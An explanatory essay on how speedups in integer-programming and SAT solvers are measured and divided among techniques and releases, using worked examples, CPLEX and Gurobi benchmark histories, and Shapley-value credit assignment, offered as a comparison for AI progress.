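# Speedups in integer-programming and SAT solvers, split by technique, as a comparison for AI progress

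## How the solvers work and how a speedup is split into parts

A solver is a general-purpose program for problems with far too many possible answers to check one by one. Integer-programming solvers look for the best plan that satisfies a list of numerical limits, where some of the quantities must be whole numbers. They can be used to decide how many warehouses to open or which crew flies which route. SAT solvers decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true, and engineers use them to verify hardware and software. Better software alone has made both kinds of solver much faster. For integer programming, Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, puts this gain since 1991 at more than a millionfold. Even a thousandfold speedup could come from three ideas that each make a solver ten times faster,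 or from about a hundred that each make it 7 percent faster.

Solvers are useful to people who study progress in AI because the effect of better software is easier to isolate in solvers than in machine learning, where better algorithms arrived together with more computing power and more data. An old solver often still runs, so a researcher can test it against its successor on the same computer and the same problems, and attribute the difference to software. The separation is imperfect because programmers tune solvers to the hardware of their day, as Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) acknowledge in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. In *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) treat SAT solving and the related field of constraint programming as branches of AI, score the entrants of successive competitions, and conclude that progress in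 both had slowed. How a speedup is split among techniques also matters for forecasts. More people (or programs) making small improvements should speed up progress if it is the sum of hundreds of such improvements, but they may add little if most of it depends on a handful of ideas.

### An integer program solved by hand

A mixed-integer program (MIP) has a linear objective, linear constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers. Wu (2026), in *Integer Programming*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, uses this small example, in which both variables must be whole:

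maximise 5x₁ + 8x₂
subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and 5x₁ + 9x₂ ≤ 45, with x₁ and x₂ zero or more.

Without the whole-number requirement, this is a linear program (LP), a much easier kind of problem. This LP is called the LP relaxation of the MIP, and its best solution is (2.25, 3.75), worth 41.25. The relaxation allows every whole-number plan, so 41.25 is a ceiling on what any such plan can be worth. Both coefficients in the objective are whole numbers, so every whole-number plan has a whole-number value, and the ceiling drops to 41.

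Rounding the LP solution fails here. The closest whole-number point, (2, 4), breaks the second constraint, because 10 + 36 = 46. The closest whole-number point that satisfies both constraints is (2, 3), which is worth only 34. The optimum is (0, 5), which is worth 40 and is far from the LP solution.

Branch and bound finds it by splitting the problem into subproblems, called nodes, that exclude the fractional answer. Wu splits on x₂, which must be either at most 3 or at least 4.

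- With x₂ ≤ 3, the LP gives (3, 3), worth 39. That is already a whole-number plan, so this side needs no further splitting.
- With x₂ ≥ 4, the LP gives (1.8, 4), worth 41. Now x₁ is fractional and the solver splits again. No plan satisfies x₁ ≥ 2. With x₁ ≤ 1 the LP gives (1, 4.44), worth 40.56.
- That last node splits on x₂ once more. With x₂ ≤ 4 the best plan is (1, 4), worth 37. With x₂ ≥ 5 it is (0, 5), worth 40.

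Nothing left could beat 40, so the search ends with a proof that (0, 5) is best. It took seven nodes, counting the original problem. The number depends on choices made during the search. *Branch-and-Bound Example 2*, a university handout from SMU, splits the same problem on x₁ first (x₁ ≤ 2 or x₁ ≥ 3), and a full search from there takes nine nodes. Rules for choosing the variable to split on are a field of research.

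Modern solvers add other components to this search. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes three families of these components, and each applies even to a problem this small.

A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. In this example, adding three quarters of the first constraint to one quarter of the second gives 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 15.75. The left side is a whole number whenever x₁ and x₂ are, so the right side can be rounded down to 15. This excludes the old LP solution, where the left side equals 15.75, but keeps every feasible whole-number solution. Solving the LP again with the cut gives (0, 5), worth 40. Because this solution is already in whole numbers, no search tree is needed. A single cut is rarely enough for real problems, but *Branch-and-Cut Algorithms for Integer Programming*,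 an encyclopedia entry, describes strong cuts as reducing the tree considerably.

Presolve simplifies a problem with quick deductions before the slow search begins, and solvers repeat some of these deductions at each node. At the node with x₂ ≥ 4, the second constraint limits 5x₁ to at most 45 − 36 = 9, so x₁ is at most 1.8. Since x₁ must be a whole number, it is at most 1. The solver therefore doesn't need to create the x₁ ≥ 2 node or split on x₁ at all.

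A primal heuristic is a quick method for finding a good plan without proving it is the best. A greedy one would raise the more valuable variable, x₂, as far as it will go, to 5, which leaves no room for x₁. This immediately gives the plan (0, 5), with a value of 40. The solver has not yet proved that 40 is optimal, but it can discard any node whose ceiling is 40 or lower.

These are the node counts for the different combinations, following Wu's order of splitting:

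| Components switched on | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Branch and bound alone | 7 |
| With presolve at the nodes | 5 |
| With the greedy heuristic | 5 |
| With presolve and the heuristic | 3 |
| With the cut, whatever else is on | 1 |

The node count does not measure running time, since the cut requires solving a second LP at the one remaining node. Still, the table shows a problem common to all attempts to divide a speedup among techniques, which is that one technique's effect can depend on which others are in use. Presolve alone reduces the count from seven nodes to five, but it changes nothing when the cut is present.

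On other problems presolve is essential. Bixby describes a customer's model with only 44 constraints and 51 variables on which branch and bound ran for 1.4 days and 32 million nodes without improving either its best plan or its ceiling. He reduced the difficulty to a problem with three variables: maximise x + y + z, subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1 and z = 0, where x and y can be any integers. The LP relaxation can always reach ½ by making x or y fractional. Each split rules out one such point but leaves another further out, so the search never ends. Presolve divides the constraint by two and rounds down, which gives x + y ≤ 0 and solves the problem.

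### A SAT formula solved by hand

A SAT solver works on a formula made of clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives of which at least one has to hold. Take four variables and five clauses:

1. p or q
2. not p, or not r, or s
3. not p, or not r, or not s
4. not p, or r, or s
5. not p, or r, or not s

The older method, DPLL (named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), combines backtracking with unit propagation. In backtracking, the solver guesses a variable's value and goes back to try the other value if the guess leads to a contradiction. In unit propagation, when all but one of the alternatives in a clause have failed, the last one must be true, so the solver sets it without guessing.

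Suppose the solver takes the variables in alphabetical order and tries "true" first. It sets p, then q, then r to true. Clause 2 then forces s to be true, and clause 3 fails. The solver goes back and makes r false. Clause 4 forces s to be true, and clause 5 fails. The solver goes back further and makes q false, but it reaches the same two contradictions, although q had nothing to do with either. After these four dead ends, it makes p false. Clause 1 then forces q to be true, and every clause holds.

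Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) avoids the repetition. At the first dead end, the solver traces which guesses caused the contradiction. Clauses 2 and 3 together rule out p and r both being true, whatever the value of s. The solver adds this to the formula as a new clause, "not p, or not r". That clause doesn't contain q, so the solver jumps back past q. With p still true, the new clause forces r to be false, and clauses 4 and 5 then produce a second contradiction. This one comes from p alone, so the solver permanently sets p to false, after two dead ends instead of four.

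The speedup from clause learning depends on the size of the formula, so no single number describes it, even in a toy example. With one irrelevant variable between p and r, the speedup is a factor of two. With ten, the fixed-order DPLL search reaches the same two contradictions once for every combination of the variables' values, for a total of 2,048 dead ends, while clause learning still reaches only two. With twenty, the ratio passes a million.

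Clause learning also came with other changes. According to Fichte and colleagues, DPLL was the dominant complete method in the early 1990s, and the CDCL solvers that displaced it from the late 1990s added backjumping (the jump past q above), data structures that make propagation faster, and branching rules that adapt during the search. The combination led to what the field calls the "CDCL Revolution". Whether it counts as one idea or four depends on how one defines a single idea and on whether the parts work separately.

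### Measuring a speedup

The natural measure of speedup on a single problem is the old solver's time divided by the new one's. For a collection of problems, the geometric mean of these ratios is more sensible than the ordinary average, which can make each of two solvers look faster than the other. If a new solver is ten times faster on one problem and ten times slower on another, the ratios are 10 and 0.1, and their ordinary average is 5.05. Swapping the two solvers gives the same average, so each appears about five times faster than the other. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n ratios together and takes the nth root, is 1, meaning that neither solver is faster overall.

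Gains from successive improvements multiply too. A solver that doubles in speed and then triples in speed is six times as fast as it was. Bixby calculates his long-run figures this way. For example, he multiplies six successive speedups in the Gurobi solver, each between 1.3 and 2.5, to get a factor of about 43. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each improvement can be assigned a share of the total. An improvement's log share is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total factor. A tenfold improvement within a thousandfold gain has a log share of one third.

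Measuring speedups by seconds saved instead of ratios would give a very different picture. If three tenfold improvements are applied in turn to a run of 1,000 seconds, the first saves 900 seconds, the second 90 and the third 9. The first would get 90 percent of the credit just for coming first, although all three are equally good. Kotthoff and colleagues report that later refinements to Quicksort, a sorting method from 1961, contributed several orders of magnitude less than the original version. But they scored running times, not ratios, so whatever came early had far more time to save.

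Timeouts make any average speedup hard to calculate. Researchers have to stop runs at some point, and Fichte and colleagues stopped theirs at 900 seconds, Bixby at 30,000. If the old solver was still running at 900 seconds and the new one finished in 9, the speedup is at least 100-fold. It could be infinite if the old solver would never finish, as on Bixby's three-variable problem without presolve. Entering 900 as the old solver's time understates the gain. Leaving out the problems that the old solver could not finish is usually worse, since those may be the ones where the new software helps most. SAT researchers often avoid the issue by counting how many problems a solver finishes within the limit. This avoids guessing about unfinished runs, but a solver that goes from solving 50 problems to solving 100 has not become twice as fast in any useful sense.

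Another common measure in SAT research is the virtual best solver, an imaginary program that picks, for each problem, whichever available solver is fastest on it. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) uses it to represent what a whole research community can do at a given time. It is also an upper limit on what any real combination of the same solvers could achieve. Adding a solver improves the virtual best solver only if the new one is the fastest on at least some problems, so a solver that is mediocre overall can contribute more than a slightly slower copy of the current best.

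### Dividing the credit between components

The obvious way to measure a component's contribution is ablation, which means switching the component off and seeing how much slower the solver gets. Ablation needs only one run per component, plus one with everything on, and it tests each component in the setting where people use it. Huang and colleagues note that researchers chose this design for cutting planes because the different kinds of cut interact so much that the results of testing each in isolation would be hard to interpret. But interactions also complicate ablation, even when there are only two components.

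Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds on a problem without components A and B, 20 seconds with only A, 25 with only B, and 10 with both. Together, the two components make the solver ten times faster. Ablation removes one component at a time from the full solver. Removing A raises the time from 10 to 25 seconds, a factor of 2.5, and removing B raises it to 20, a factor of 2. The product of these factors is 5, half the actual speedup. Testing each component as the first addition overstates the speedup, since A gives a factor of 5 and B a factor of 4, for a product of 20.

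Both measurements are correct. A and B partly do the same job, so each adds less speed once the other is in place. By ablation, A accounts for 40 percent of the log speedup and B for 30 percent. Either component could have provided the remaining 30 percent.

Ablation can also overstate the total speedup when components need each other. For example, Huang and colleagues note that some primal heuristics only improve an existing plan, so they depend on other heuristics to supply one. If two such components did nothing alone but gave a tenfold speedup together, ablation would credit each with the full tenfold, or a hundredfold between them. A table of ablation results can therefore add up to too little or too much, and readers can't tell which from the table alone.

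The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is one way to make the parts add up. It imagines the components joining the solver one at a time, records what each adds when it joins, and averages over every possible order. With speedups in logarithms, the credit of component i among n components is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(S + i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all n! joining orders, S is the set of components already present when i joins, and v is the logarithm of the speedup that a set achieves. Fréchette and colleagues point out that the two simpler measures are special cases: standalone performance assumes that a component joins first, and ablation assumes that it joins last. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that divides the whole gain, gives nothing to a component that never helps, treats interchangeable components alike, and adds up consistently when two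 performance measures are combined.

A and B can be added in only two orders. Adding A first gives a speedup of 5, and adding it second gives 2.5. Averaging these in logarithms gives the square root of 5 × 2.5, or about 3.5. The same average for B is the square root of 4 × 2, or about 2.8. The two averages multiply to the full speedup of 10.

| Way of giving credit | A | B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
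| Each added first | 5× | 4× | 20× |
| Each removed from the full solver | 2.5× | 2× | 5× |
| Shapley value | 3.5× | 2.8× | 10× |
| By date, if A came first | 5× | 2× | 10× |
| By date, if B came first | 2.5× | 4× | 10× |

The drawback is that every combination of components needs its own run, and there are 1,024 combinations for ten components and more than a million for twenty. Fréchette and colleagues avoid this because their components are whole solvers. The virtual best solver's time on a problem is the shortest individual time, so one run of each solver is enough to calculate any combination's score. The same method can't predict how a cut and a presolve rule will behave together inside one program.

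The last two rows of the table follow the historical order instead of averaging over all orders. Kotthoff and colleagues argue for a similar approach when the aim is to credit ideas rather than choose software. In their example, algorithm 1 solves two problems, algorithms 2 and 3 each solve a different one of those two, and only algorithm 4 solves a third problem. The Shapley values, in problems solved, are 1, ½, ½ and 1. Their "temporal" Shapley value averages only over orders that match the dates when the algorithms appeared. If algorithms 2 and 3 appeared in 2015, algorithm 1 in 2016 and algorithm 4 in 2017, the credits become 0, 1, 1 and 1, because algorithms 2 and 3 had already solved both of algorithm 1's problems.

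The choice of scoring method changes the rankings. Among SAT solvers for randomly generated formulas, dimetheus (2014) ranked first by ordinary Shapley value but ninth by the temporal version, because strong early solvers could already solve many of the same problems. The choice also affects the finding that progress had slowed. The temporal version gives nearly all the credit for a problem to the first solver that solves it, and almost none to a later one that solves it a hundred times faster. The SAT finding is therefore mainly about newly solved problems in one fixed collection rather than speed.

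### Three meanings of "few or many"

The question "Did the gain come from a few large steps or many small ones?" combines three questions, and the answers can differ for the same solver.

Log shares and ablations measure how a speedup divides among ideas, and the answer depends on how the ideas are listed. Bixby names nine families of cutting planes in the integer-programming codes that appeared from 1998, and describes presolve as "numerous small ideas". Someone who lists "cutting planes" and "presolve" as single items will tend to find a few large contributions, while someone who lists each family and rule separately may find dozens of modest ones in the same software.

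A speedup can also be divided among releases. A release combines many changes, so a large jump between two versions may not come from a single breakthrough. On Bixby's timeline, plain branch and bound remained the state of the art in commercial codes until 1998, although Gomory had published cutting-plane algorithms in 1957 and others had added to them through the 1970s and 1980s. Bixby describes the 1998 jump as mining a theoretical backlog, in which many ideas, some of them forty years old, entered commercial software at about the same time. The gain from one idea can also be spread over several versions, when programmers introduce it in one and spend the next five getting it to work well.

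An average speedup shows almost nothing about how the gain is divided among problems. A technique that doubles the speed on each of ten test problems has a geometric mean speedup of 2. So does a technique that makes one of them 1,024 times faster and leaves the other nine unchanged, because the tenth root of 1,024 is 2. The second technique could cut one user's wait from seventeen minutes to one second, while users with the other nine problems would see no benefit.

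## Successive versions of integer-programming solvers on the same machine

Most comparisons of old and new integer-programming solvers have used CPLEX, a commercial solver that Bixby first developed in the 1980s. According to Huang and colleagues, he co-founded a competitor, Gurobi, in 2008, so his figures for both products come from someone who helped make them. Published estimates of the speedup from better software range from about fivefold to more than a millionfold. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, but two comparisons of the same pair of CPLEX versions gave speedups of 67.9 times and 29,530 times.

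### Twelve versions of CPLEX

*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes the test that produced the larger figure. In late 2007, Bixby recompiled twelve CPLEX releases for the same type of computer, from version 1.2 (1991), the first that could handle whole-number variables, to version 11.0 (2007). He ran each one on 1,892 real-world models, with a limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) per run.

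The models came from a library he had built over almost twenty years from academic and industrial sources. His later slides put the number at 1,852. The full library held 2,791 models, and he removed 559 that were too easy, 348 near-copies of others, and 22 whose LP relaxation was itself too hard. Dropping easy models raises the measured speedup, because there is almost no room to improve on a model that the old version already solves in a fraction of a second.

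Bixby compared each version only with the one before it. For each pair, he kept the models that at least one of the two versions solved within the time limit, divided the older version's time by the newer one's, and took the geometric mean of these ratios. If one version ran out of time, he entered 30,000 seconds for it. He then multiplied the eleven geometric means to get a total speedup of 29,530 from version 1.2 to version 11.0, but he never compared those two versions directly.

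The speedups were uneven. Version 2.1 was about 3.1 times faster than 1.2, and version 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times faster than 2.1. Bixby attributes the second speedup to the dual simplex algorithm, a method for solving LPs, which had matured by then. Version 6.0 barely improved on its predecessor, but version 6.5, which he dates to 1998, was more than ten times faster than 6.0. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010) extends the series to CPLEX 12.2 and puts the total speedup at 55,000 times.

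### Why a direct comparison gives 67.9

Andrea Lodi compared versions 1.2 and 11.0 directly in a 2010 book chapter. According to Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, he found a geometric-mean speedup of 67.9 on 1,734 models. He also found that, on the same hardware, version 1.2 solved 15.0 percent of 1,852 models within 30,000 seconds and version 11.0 solved 67.1 percent.

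Those percentages explain most of the gap between the two figures. Version 1.2 failed on 85 percent of the models, so its actual solving time for most of them is unknown. If timeouts count as 30,000 seconds, a model that timed out in version 1.2 and that version 11.0 solves in 100 seconds shows a speedup of 300, however much longer version 1.2 would have needed. With this limit, a direct average could reach 29,530 only if the solving time for nearly every model fell from 30,000 seconds to about one second.

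The models that neither version solved lower the average further. Version 11.0 solved about 1,240 of the 1,852 models, so it failed to solve at least 490 of the 1,734 in Lodi's average. If he recorded timeouts as the time limit, those models count as having no speedup, and leaving them out would raise the average from 67.9 to about 360.

Bixby's method avoids most of this, since two neighbouring versions can solve many of the same models. But his product of speedups has a different weakness, which is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose there are three versions, two models, and a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

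| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Model Q | timeout | timeout | 100 s |

Neither version A nor version B solves model Q, so only model P counts when comparing them, and the speedup is 100. From B to C, the speedup is 1 on P and 100 on Q, for a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a speedup of 1,000 from A to C, but comparing A with C directly gives 100 on both models, for an average of 100.

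The product of 1,000 relies on a guess about model Q, because nobody waited long enough to measure Q's speedup between A and B. If the changes that made P a hundred times faster would have done the same for Q, the product is right or even too low. If they did nothing for Q, it may be far too high. Bixby's 29,530 rests on the same assumption at each of its eleven steps, because the later steps count many models that the early versions could not realistically solve. He calls the total a "projected" improvement. The direct figure of 67.9 needs no such assumption, but it is a lower limit set largely by Lodi's time limit. Neither figure is the speedup a user would have seen on a typical model.

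### How the time limit changes the answer

Koch and colleagues designed their 2022 study to separate these effects. For each problem, they compared the fastest commercial solver from around 2001 (CPLEX 7.0 or Xpress 14.10, with MOSEK 3.2 for LPs only) with the fastest from around 2020 (CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 or Xpress 8.11, with MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4 for LPs only). Taking the fastest result on each problem in this way is called using a "virtual best solver". The integer-programming problems came from three editions of MIPLIB, a public collection of test problems. They excluded problems that no new solver could finish in six hours and problems too easy to time, which left 339.

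The old solvers finished 105 of the 339 problems within 24 hours on a modern computer, and the new ones were about 50 times faster on those. The paper gives no speedup for the rest. In the 2017 edition's benchmark set, none of the old solvers could finish 149 of the 240 problems (62 percent) within 24 hours. The new solvers finished 123 of those 149 in less than ten minutes each, and their geometric-mean time on all 149 was 104 seconds. Dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds would give a speedup of 830, which the paper calls misleading because the old solvers were stopped at 24 hours without finishing.

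They also calculated what would have happened if they had combined everything into one score. Some benchmarks penalise failure by entering ten or even a hundred times the time limit for each unsolved problem. On the 2017 benchmark set, the same software could then appear to have gained any of the following factors:

| Time limit | Timeouts entered at the limit | At ten times the limit | At a hundred times the limit |
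|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The number of timeouts almost entirely determines the results in the table. In the 24-hour row, each tenfold increase in the penalty multiplies the result by about 4.9, because multiplying roughly 70 percent of the ratios by ten raises their geometric mean by that factor. If 70 percent of the old runs time out under either limit, raising the limit from one hour to 24 should increase the mean about ninefold, and it rose from 37 to 335. The extra time helped the old solvers little, as only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours.

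The fiftyfold figure has its own biases. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while the old integer-programming codes could use only one, so some of the progress attributed to algorithms comes from using hardware that the old programs left idle. The old programs were also run as originally compiled, whereas Bixby recompiled his, so they couldn't use newer processor instructions. Companies had also spent years tuning their solvers on MIPLIB problems, which may exaggerate progress, according to the paper. But the figure may also understate progress, because the average covers only the problems that were already solvable in 2001, less than a third of the set. Results vary widely even among those problems. On nw04, an airline-style test problem, the old and new solvers both took about two seconds, while on others the time fell from as much as 6,000 seconds to less than one.

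To measure the hardware speedup, Koch and colleagues ran the same old CPLEX code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on their 2018-era desktop processor. The newer processor was 21 times faster on average over 33 LPs, with a range of 16 to 47. A second test, using a specialised algorithm that had not changed between the two CPLEX versions, gave a speedup of about 20, though this halved when the new machine's other cores were busy. Over these two decades, software therefore contributed more than hardware to integer programming (50 times against 20) and less to linear programming (9 times against 20).

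Bixby claims a much larger advantage for software. In his 2017 slides, he says that current software on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a current computer. His 2015 slides gave a factor of 400. Both figures depend on his multiplied speedups, and nobody could run a modern solver on a 1991 computer, because it needs far more memory than those machines had.

The table below gives the main results as yearly rates, which are easier to compare. Two of its rows come from studies that Koch and colleagues summarise, one by Bixby and four co-authors (2004) and one by Achterberg and Wunderling (2013).

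| Comparison | Period | Speedup | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0, steps multiplied | 1991–2007 | 29,530× | 1.90× |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0, direct | 1991–2007 | 67.9× | 1.30× |
| CPLEX 5.0 to 8.0, direct | 1997–2002 | about 12× | 1.64× |
| CPLEX 8.0 to 12.5, direct | 2002–2012 | 4.71× | 1.17× |
| Gurobi 1.0 to 7.0, steps multiplied | 2009–2017 | 43.2× | 1.60× |
| Best solvers of each date, direct | about 2001–2020 | about 50× | 1.22× |

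The two multiplied series give 60 to 90 percent a year, and three of the four direct comparisons give 17 to 30 percent. The fourth covers the years around the 1998 release. The table can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down, because the method changes from row to row along with the dates. Gurobi's 43-fold gain in eight years nearly equals the whole industry's gain over twenty years in the last row, so the two figures can't describe the same kind of problem.

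### Harder and larger problems gained more

The averages in the table also mix models that gained very different amounts. In the comparison of CPLEX 5.0 with 8.0, the overall speedup was about 12 across 758 models, but 528 on those that took version 5.0 more than 27 hours. Achterberg and Wunderling's 4.71 is an average over 2,928 models, and version 8.0 could already solve three quarters of them within the limit of 10,000 seconds. On the models that were hard for version 8.0, they measured speedups of up to 78.6. That still understates the gain, since version 8.0 timed out on 732 models and version 12.5 on only 87.

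Some of this pattern is a selection effect. A solver's time on a problem depends partly on luck, because a tie between two equally good choices can go either way. Koch and colleagues showed this by shuffling the rows and columns of their test problems, which leaves the mathematics unchanged but can change the running time a lot. A list of the problems on which the old solver was slowest will include some on which it was merely unlucky, and almost any other solver would look better on those. The old solvers were also more erratic, with an average variability score of 0.138, compared with 0.070 for the new ones running on a single core.

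Sorting by size avoids this problem, because the number of constraints in a model doesn't depend on how any solver performs. The evidence comes from linear programming. Between 1997 and 2001, CPLEX became 2.3 times faster on average over 677 models, but more than 20 times faster on those with over 500,000 constraints.

An extreme example is a production-planning LP with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In 2002 Bixby started CPLEX 1.0 (1988) on this model, using a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it ran for 29.8 days. On the same kind of machine, CPLEX 5.0 (1997) took an hour and a half and CPLEX 9.0 (2003) took 59.1 seconds, a 43,500-fold speedup over CPLEX 1.0. Bixby notes in his 2015 slides that the algorithm was the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, so the gain must have come from better ways of carrying it out. This is a single model, and Bixby presumably picked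 it because it was striking.

Koch and colleagues describe a typical life cycle for a hard integer program. At first no solver can solve it, and the step from unsolvable to solved is almost always due to better algorithms. Software and hardware improvements then both reduce the solving time until the problem counts as easy, after which further speedup comes mostly from hardware. A study's average speedup therefore depends on how many of its problems are at each stage. Koch and colleagues list five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB that remained unsolved despite substantial effort.

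The test collections favour hard problems, because people rarely submit one that a solver handled quickly on the first try. But they also underrepresent the hardest problems, because users avoid writing models that current software can't cope with. In *MIPLIB 2010*, Koch and colleagues warn that developers tend to tune solvers to models already known to be solvable, so they added many that solvers could not yet solve. Of the 361 problems in that edition, 134 had no known optimal solution when it was published.

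### How the gain divides among releases

Each version's share of the total speedup, measured on a log scale, shows how evenly the gains were spread across versions. Bixby published two sets of Gurobi's own figures for its solver, in 2015 and 2017. The shares below use the 2017 set.

| Gurobi release | Speedup over previous release, 2015 slides | Same, 2017 slides | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.4× | 2.2× | 21% |
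| 3.0 | 2.2× | 1.9× | 17% |
| 4.0 | 1.3× | 1.3× | 7% |
| 5.0 | 2.0× | 1.7× | 14% |
| 6.0 | 2.2× | 1.9× | 17% |
| 7.0 | – | 2.5× | 24% |

No single release dominates the six. Their shares range from 7 to 24 percent, and an even split would give each 17 percent.

The two middle columns give different figures for the same pairs of programs. By version 6.0, the total is 27.6 in the 2015 slides and 17.6 in the 2017 slides. The published totals for version 5.0 are 16.2 in Bixby's 2012 article, 12.8 in the 2015 slides and 9.3 in the 2017 slides. Since the programs were the same, the test conditions must have changed. One likely cause is a change in the library of test models, though Bixby doesn't give a reason. The shares changed less than the totals, because the later figures are lower for nearly every release.

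CPLEX's gains were concentrated in fewer releases than Gurobi's. Bixby says only that the 1998 speedup exceeded 10, and a factor of exactly 10 would be 22 percent of the log gain from 1991 to 2007. The step to version 3.0 adds 17 percent and the step to 2.1 adds 11, so three of the eleven steps account for half the log gain. The other eight average a speedup of about 1.9 each, almost exactly the average for a Gurobi release. Bixby multiplies the CPLEX and Gurobi speedups to get 1.3 million over a quarter of a century, and the 1998 release accounts for about 16 percent of that combined gain on a log scale.

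The 1998 release, CPLEX 6.5, seems to have brought a smaller speedup on other models. The direct comparison of CPLEX 5.0 with 8.0, which spans that release and several others, found a total speedup of only about 12 times on 758 models. If version 6.5 had been ten times faster on those models too, all the other changes between 1997 and 2002 would have added just 20 percent. More likely, the release sped up those models less than it sped up Bixby's.

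These shares also depend on when companies release new versions. If Gurobi had skipped version 2.0, the work in 2.0 and 3.0 would appear as a single 4.3-fold step with about 38 percent of the log gain.

### The 1998 release

Version 6.5 got its speed from theory that had gone unused, partly because the older codes worked well. Bixby recounts that the codes of the early 1970s were good enough to make integer programming practical, but that their dominance then held the field back. Until the late 1990s, commercial codes became faster only because computers and LP algorithms improved.

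Researchers had already shown that the unused ideas worked. Crowder, Johnson and Padberg (1983) modified a commercial IBM solver, MPSX/370, to use cutting planes and presolve on problems whose variables are all 0 or 1. Van Roy and Wolsey (1987) did the same for more general problems with another commercial code, SCICONIC. Both teams solved real models that had seemed intractable with ordinary branch and bound, but the vendors still didn't adopt the methods. Around 1991, researchers at Georgia Tech released MINTO, the first general-purpose code to use cutting planes systematically, but it was a research tool and few people used it for applications.

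Software design was another obstacle, because most of the powerful solvers were closed systems that researchers had to work around to add cuts between one LP and the next. Bixby quotes Grötschel and Holland, who complained in 1991 that MPSX was poorly suited to this. The first CPLEX versions introduced a "callable library", which let other programs use the LP solver as a component, and nearly all later solvers copied the design. By 1998 the LP solver was also much faster and more reliable than when most of the theory appeared.

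The CPLEX developers set out to include as many of the old ideas as possible in version 6.5. Bixby writes that with this version, arguably for the first time, users could solve a significant fraction of real problems with the default settings. He adds that leading researchers would have called this impossible a few years earlier. Linderoth and Lodi, in *MILP Software*, similarly describe modern solvers as a synthesis of ideas from the literature that vendors engineered into commercial products.

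Bixby's slides list what distinguished the generation of solvers that began in 1998. Besides the nine families of cuts and the many small presolve rules, these solvers had a stable dual simplex algorithm, new rules for choosing variables and nodes that drew on work on the travelling salesman problem, and a fast way to tighten the variables' bounds at every node. They also tried twelve heuristics at the start of the search and repeated the ones that worked. The cuts and heuristics alone make 21 items. If these had contributed equally to a tenfold speedup, each would have made the solver about 12 percent faster. One of them could also have given a factor of five and the rest together a factor of two. Distinguishing these cases takes ablation experiments, because the timing of the release is consistent with both.

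We can't tell from the solver's logs how much each technique contributed either. In the logs Bixby gives for a supply-chain model, CPLEX 5.0 solved it after exploring 489,870 nodes, and CPLEX 11.0 found the same optimum after 12. CPLEX 11.0 added 85 flow cuts, 60 implied-bound cuts, 41 mixed-integer rounding cuts and 29 Gomory cuts. Any one of these four kinds might have been enough, or all of them might have been necessary, and the solver also used presolve and heuristics. Outsiders often don't know what a release contains. Linderoth and Lodi point out that vendors keep implementation details secret because revealing them would help competitors.

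Solvers sped up sharply in 1998, but researchers had done most of the intellectual work behind this over the previous three decades. That year, a company decided to do the engineering and had an LP solver good enough to make it worthwhile.

Solvers kept getting faster after 1998, even though a backlog like this can only be used up once. Gurobi's releases from 2009 on averaged a 1.9-fold speedup each by the company's own measurements, and Koch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that solvers were still improving significantly with every release. They also reported signs of diminishing returns, with each new idea helping fewer problems. Overall speed can still improve significantly if developers keep adding specialised techniques. For example, a technique that makes 5 percent of problems a hundred times faster and does nothing for the rest raises the geometric mean speed by 26 percent.

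### Linear programming sped up and then stalled

Progress in linear programming slowed sharply after a long run of large gains. Bixby's tests of CPLEX found that the software became 3,300 times faster from 1988 to 2004, or about 66 percent faster a year, while computers became 1,600 times faster. For each model and version, he used the fastest of three algorithms: the primal simplex method, the dual simplex method, and the barrier method, which moves through the interior of the set of feasible solutions instead of along its edges.

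By the mid-1980s, after nearly forty years of work on the simplex method, most experts thought that LP software was mature and that only faster machines would help. But in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a new interior-point algorithm, which led to the barrier methods. Competition from these methods revived work on the simplex method, which unexpectedly kept pace. Bixby lists several advances from around 1990, including better rules for choosing each step of the dual simplex method and much faster linear algebra for large models in which most coefficients are zero.

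A weak starting point could have inflated the factor of 3,300. In the mid-1980s, LP software for personal computers was well behind mainframe software. In a 1986 comparison, a leading PC code ran 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe solver, on a machine that was about 15 times slower, so the software accounted for a factor of about 11. But Bixby's own code was reasonably good for its day. Bixby (2002) recalls that around 1986 it ran on average twice as fast as XMP, a successful portable code, on many of the standard test problems.

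Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had made essentially no progress since 2004, and he repeated the point in his 2017 slides. The ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured over roughly 2001 to 2020 amounts to about 12 percent a year. They note that a given algorithm in a given solver often showed no improvement, and that the gain came from improvement in the fastest available choice. Better use of parallel processors also helped the barrier method. Larger memories mattered more for what users could do, since the switch to 64-bit computing let solvers handle LPs that would not have fitted into a 2001 machine.

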